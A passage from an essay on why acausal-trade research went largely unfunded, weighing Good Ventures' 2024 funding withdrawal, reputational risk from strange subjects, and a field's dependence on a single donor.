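Funding produced some of the digital minds field's advantages, so those advantages can't fully explain why the field was funded. Its funding was also insecure. *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures* gives what it calls a speculative estimate that Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that had studied both animals and digital sentience, lost significant support for digital sentience after the 2024 decision. Other donors had partly filled the gap but had made no long-term commitments.

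### Would acausal research embarrass a funder?

Reporters could easily make acausal research look foolish by linking it to Roko's basilisk, which is already famous and relies on reasoning similar to that behind acausal cooperation. An article could say that a foundation was paying people to prepare for blackmail by imaginary machines. Correcting this would take several paragraphs about Newcomb's problem, and most readers would still remember the headline.

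However, a grant's strangeness is a poor guide to whether it will cause trouble. One reader of Berger's post observed that most of the hostile coverage of effective altruism over the previous year concerned either work that Good Ventures was still funding, such as AI safety, or the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor. Another pointed to Wytham Abbey, a large country house near Oxford that Open Philanthropy had paid for. Buying a venue is not strange, but many people thought this purchase clashed with the movement's values.

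This evidence is weaker than it looks, because funders had been giving much less to the strangest subjects. Small, obscure grants attract few reporters, and coverage might change if the sums grew. A third reader's comments about research on the welfare of future AI systems could apply equally to acausal trade. He said that even his highly educated friends outside effective altruism found that research very strange, and that he could easily write a hostile article about it.

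The size of the possible harm matters more than the chance of a bad headline. Suppose a $100,000 grant has a 1% chance of causing an article that does the foundation $1 million worth of damage. The expected cost is $10,000, or a tenth of the grant. If the article also made governments less willing to listen to the foundation's advice on AI, and that damage was worth $100 million, the expected cost would be about $1 million, or ten times the grant. Moskovitz's concern for his political influence was reasonable if he thought the larger loss was realistic. Habryka, by contrast, expected that avoiding odd subjects would drive away thoughtful people who respect intellectual honesty, and that the movement would lose some of its influence with them.

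Another funder would not necessarily solve the problem. If strange research damages the whole movement, the damage is similar whoever pays for it, and a less cautious donor might make it worse. One participant in the forum discussion argued that the movement could not expect both better public relations and a wider range of funders. Moskovitz answered that spreading grants across several donors reduces some of the risks some of the time. It would at least reduce his own share of the blame and the time he had to spend on the subject.

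### One donor's limits and a whole field's dependence

Good Ventures has no duty to fund ideas that its founders don't want to defend. The problem is how many people relied on its choices. A large foundation can spend a tiny part of its budget on a subject and still provide nearly all of that subject's funding. At $600 million a year in grants, a withdrawal of up to 5% could remove as much as $30 million.

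Berger acknowledged that such heavy reliance on Good Ventures was a structural risk, especially for work on global catastrophes. By the start of 2025 Open Philanthropy was putting more effort into advising other donors, and its *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* describes early success at this. But Habryka, who had worked on two programmes meant to bring more funders into the field, said that Open Philanthropy had repeatedly discouraged him. Moskovitz said he was sorry if this had happened, and accepted much of the responsibility for the time lost.

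Dependence on a donor can discourage work that the donor never considers. Good Ventures published no list of the causes it was leaving, so a young researcher in 2024 could not tell whether acausal trade was among them, and a career in the subject would have looked risky whether or not it was. Moskovitz accepted that his decisions had a "chilling effect", which he had not intended and promised to try to reduce. A clear refusal might have done less harm than the uncertainty, since it would have shown other donors where their money was needed.

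The record on the test's first question is strong, because Good Ventures, a major funder, openly withdrew money partly over the harm that strange subjects did to its reputation. However, none of the subjects known to have lost money was acausal research, and most of the neglect came before the withdrawal. Habryka, a critic of lukeprog, recalled that before the change, Good Ventures almost never rejected a grant that Open Philanthropy recommended. If acausal research received no explicit grant in those years, the reason was probably Open Philanthropy's own judgment or a lack of applications. Open Philanthropy did count strangeness against a subject in 2021, so reputation may have mattered earlier, but less visibly.

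On the second question, until October 2025 Good Ventures was as cautious about digital minds as anyone could expect it to be about acausal research. A refusal after that date would need another reason, such as the lack of other funders to share the burden. On the third, fear of embarrassment can justify one foundation's refusal, a private grant or a less colourful project title, but it has no bearing on whether the research is worth doing. The field also didn't need a foundation of Good Ventures' size. One moderately rich person who didn't mind being laughed at could have given as much as all donors have openly given to acausal research since 2018, but hardly anyone offered until 2025.
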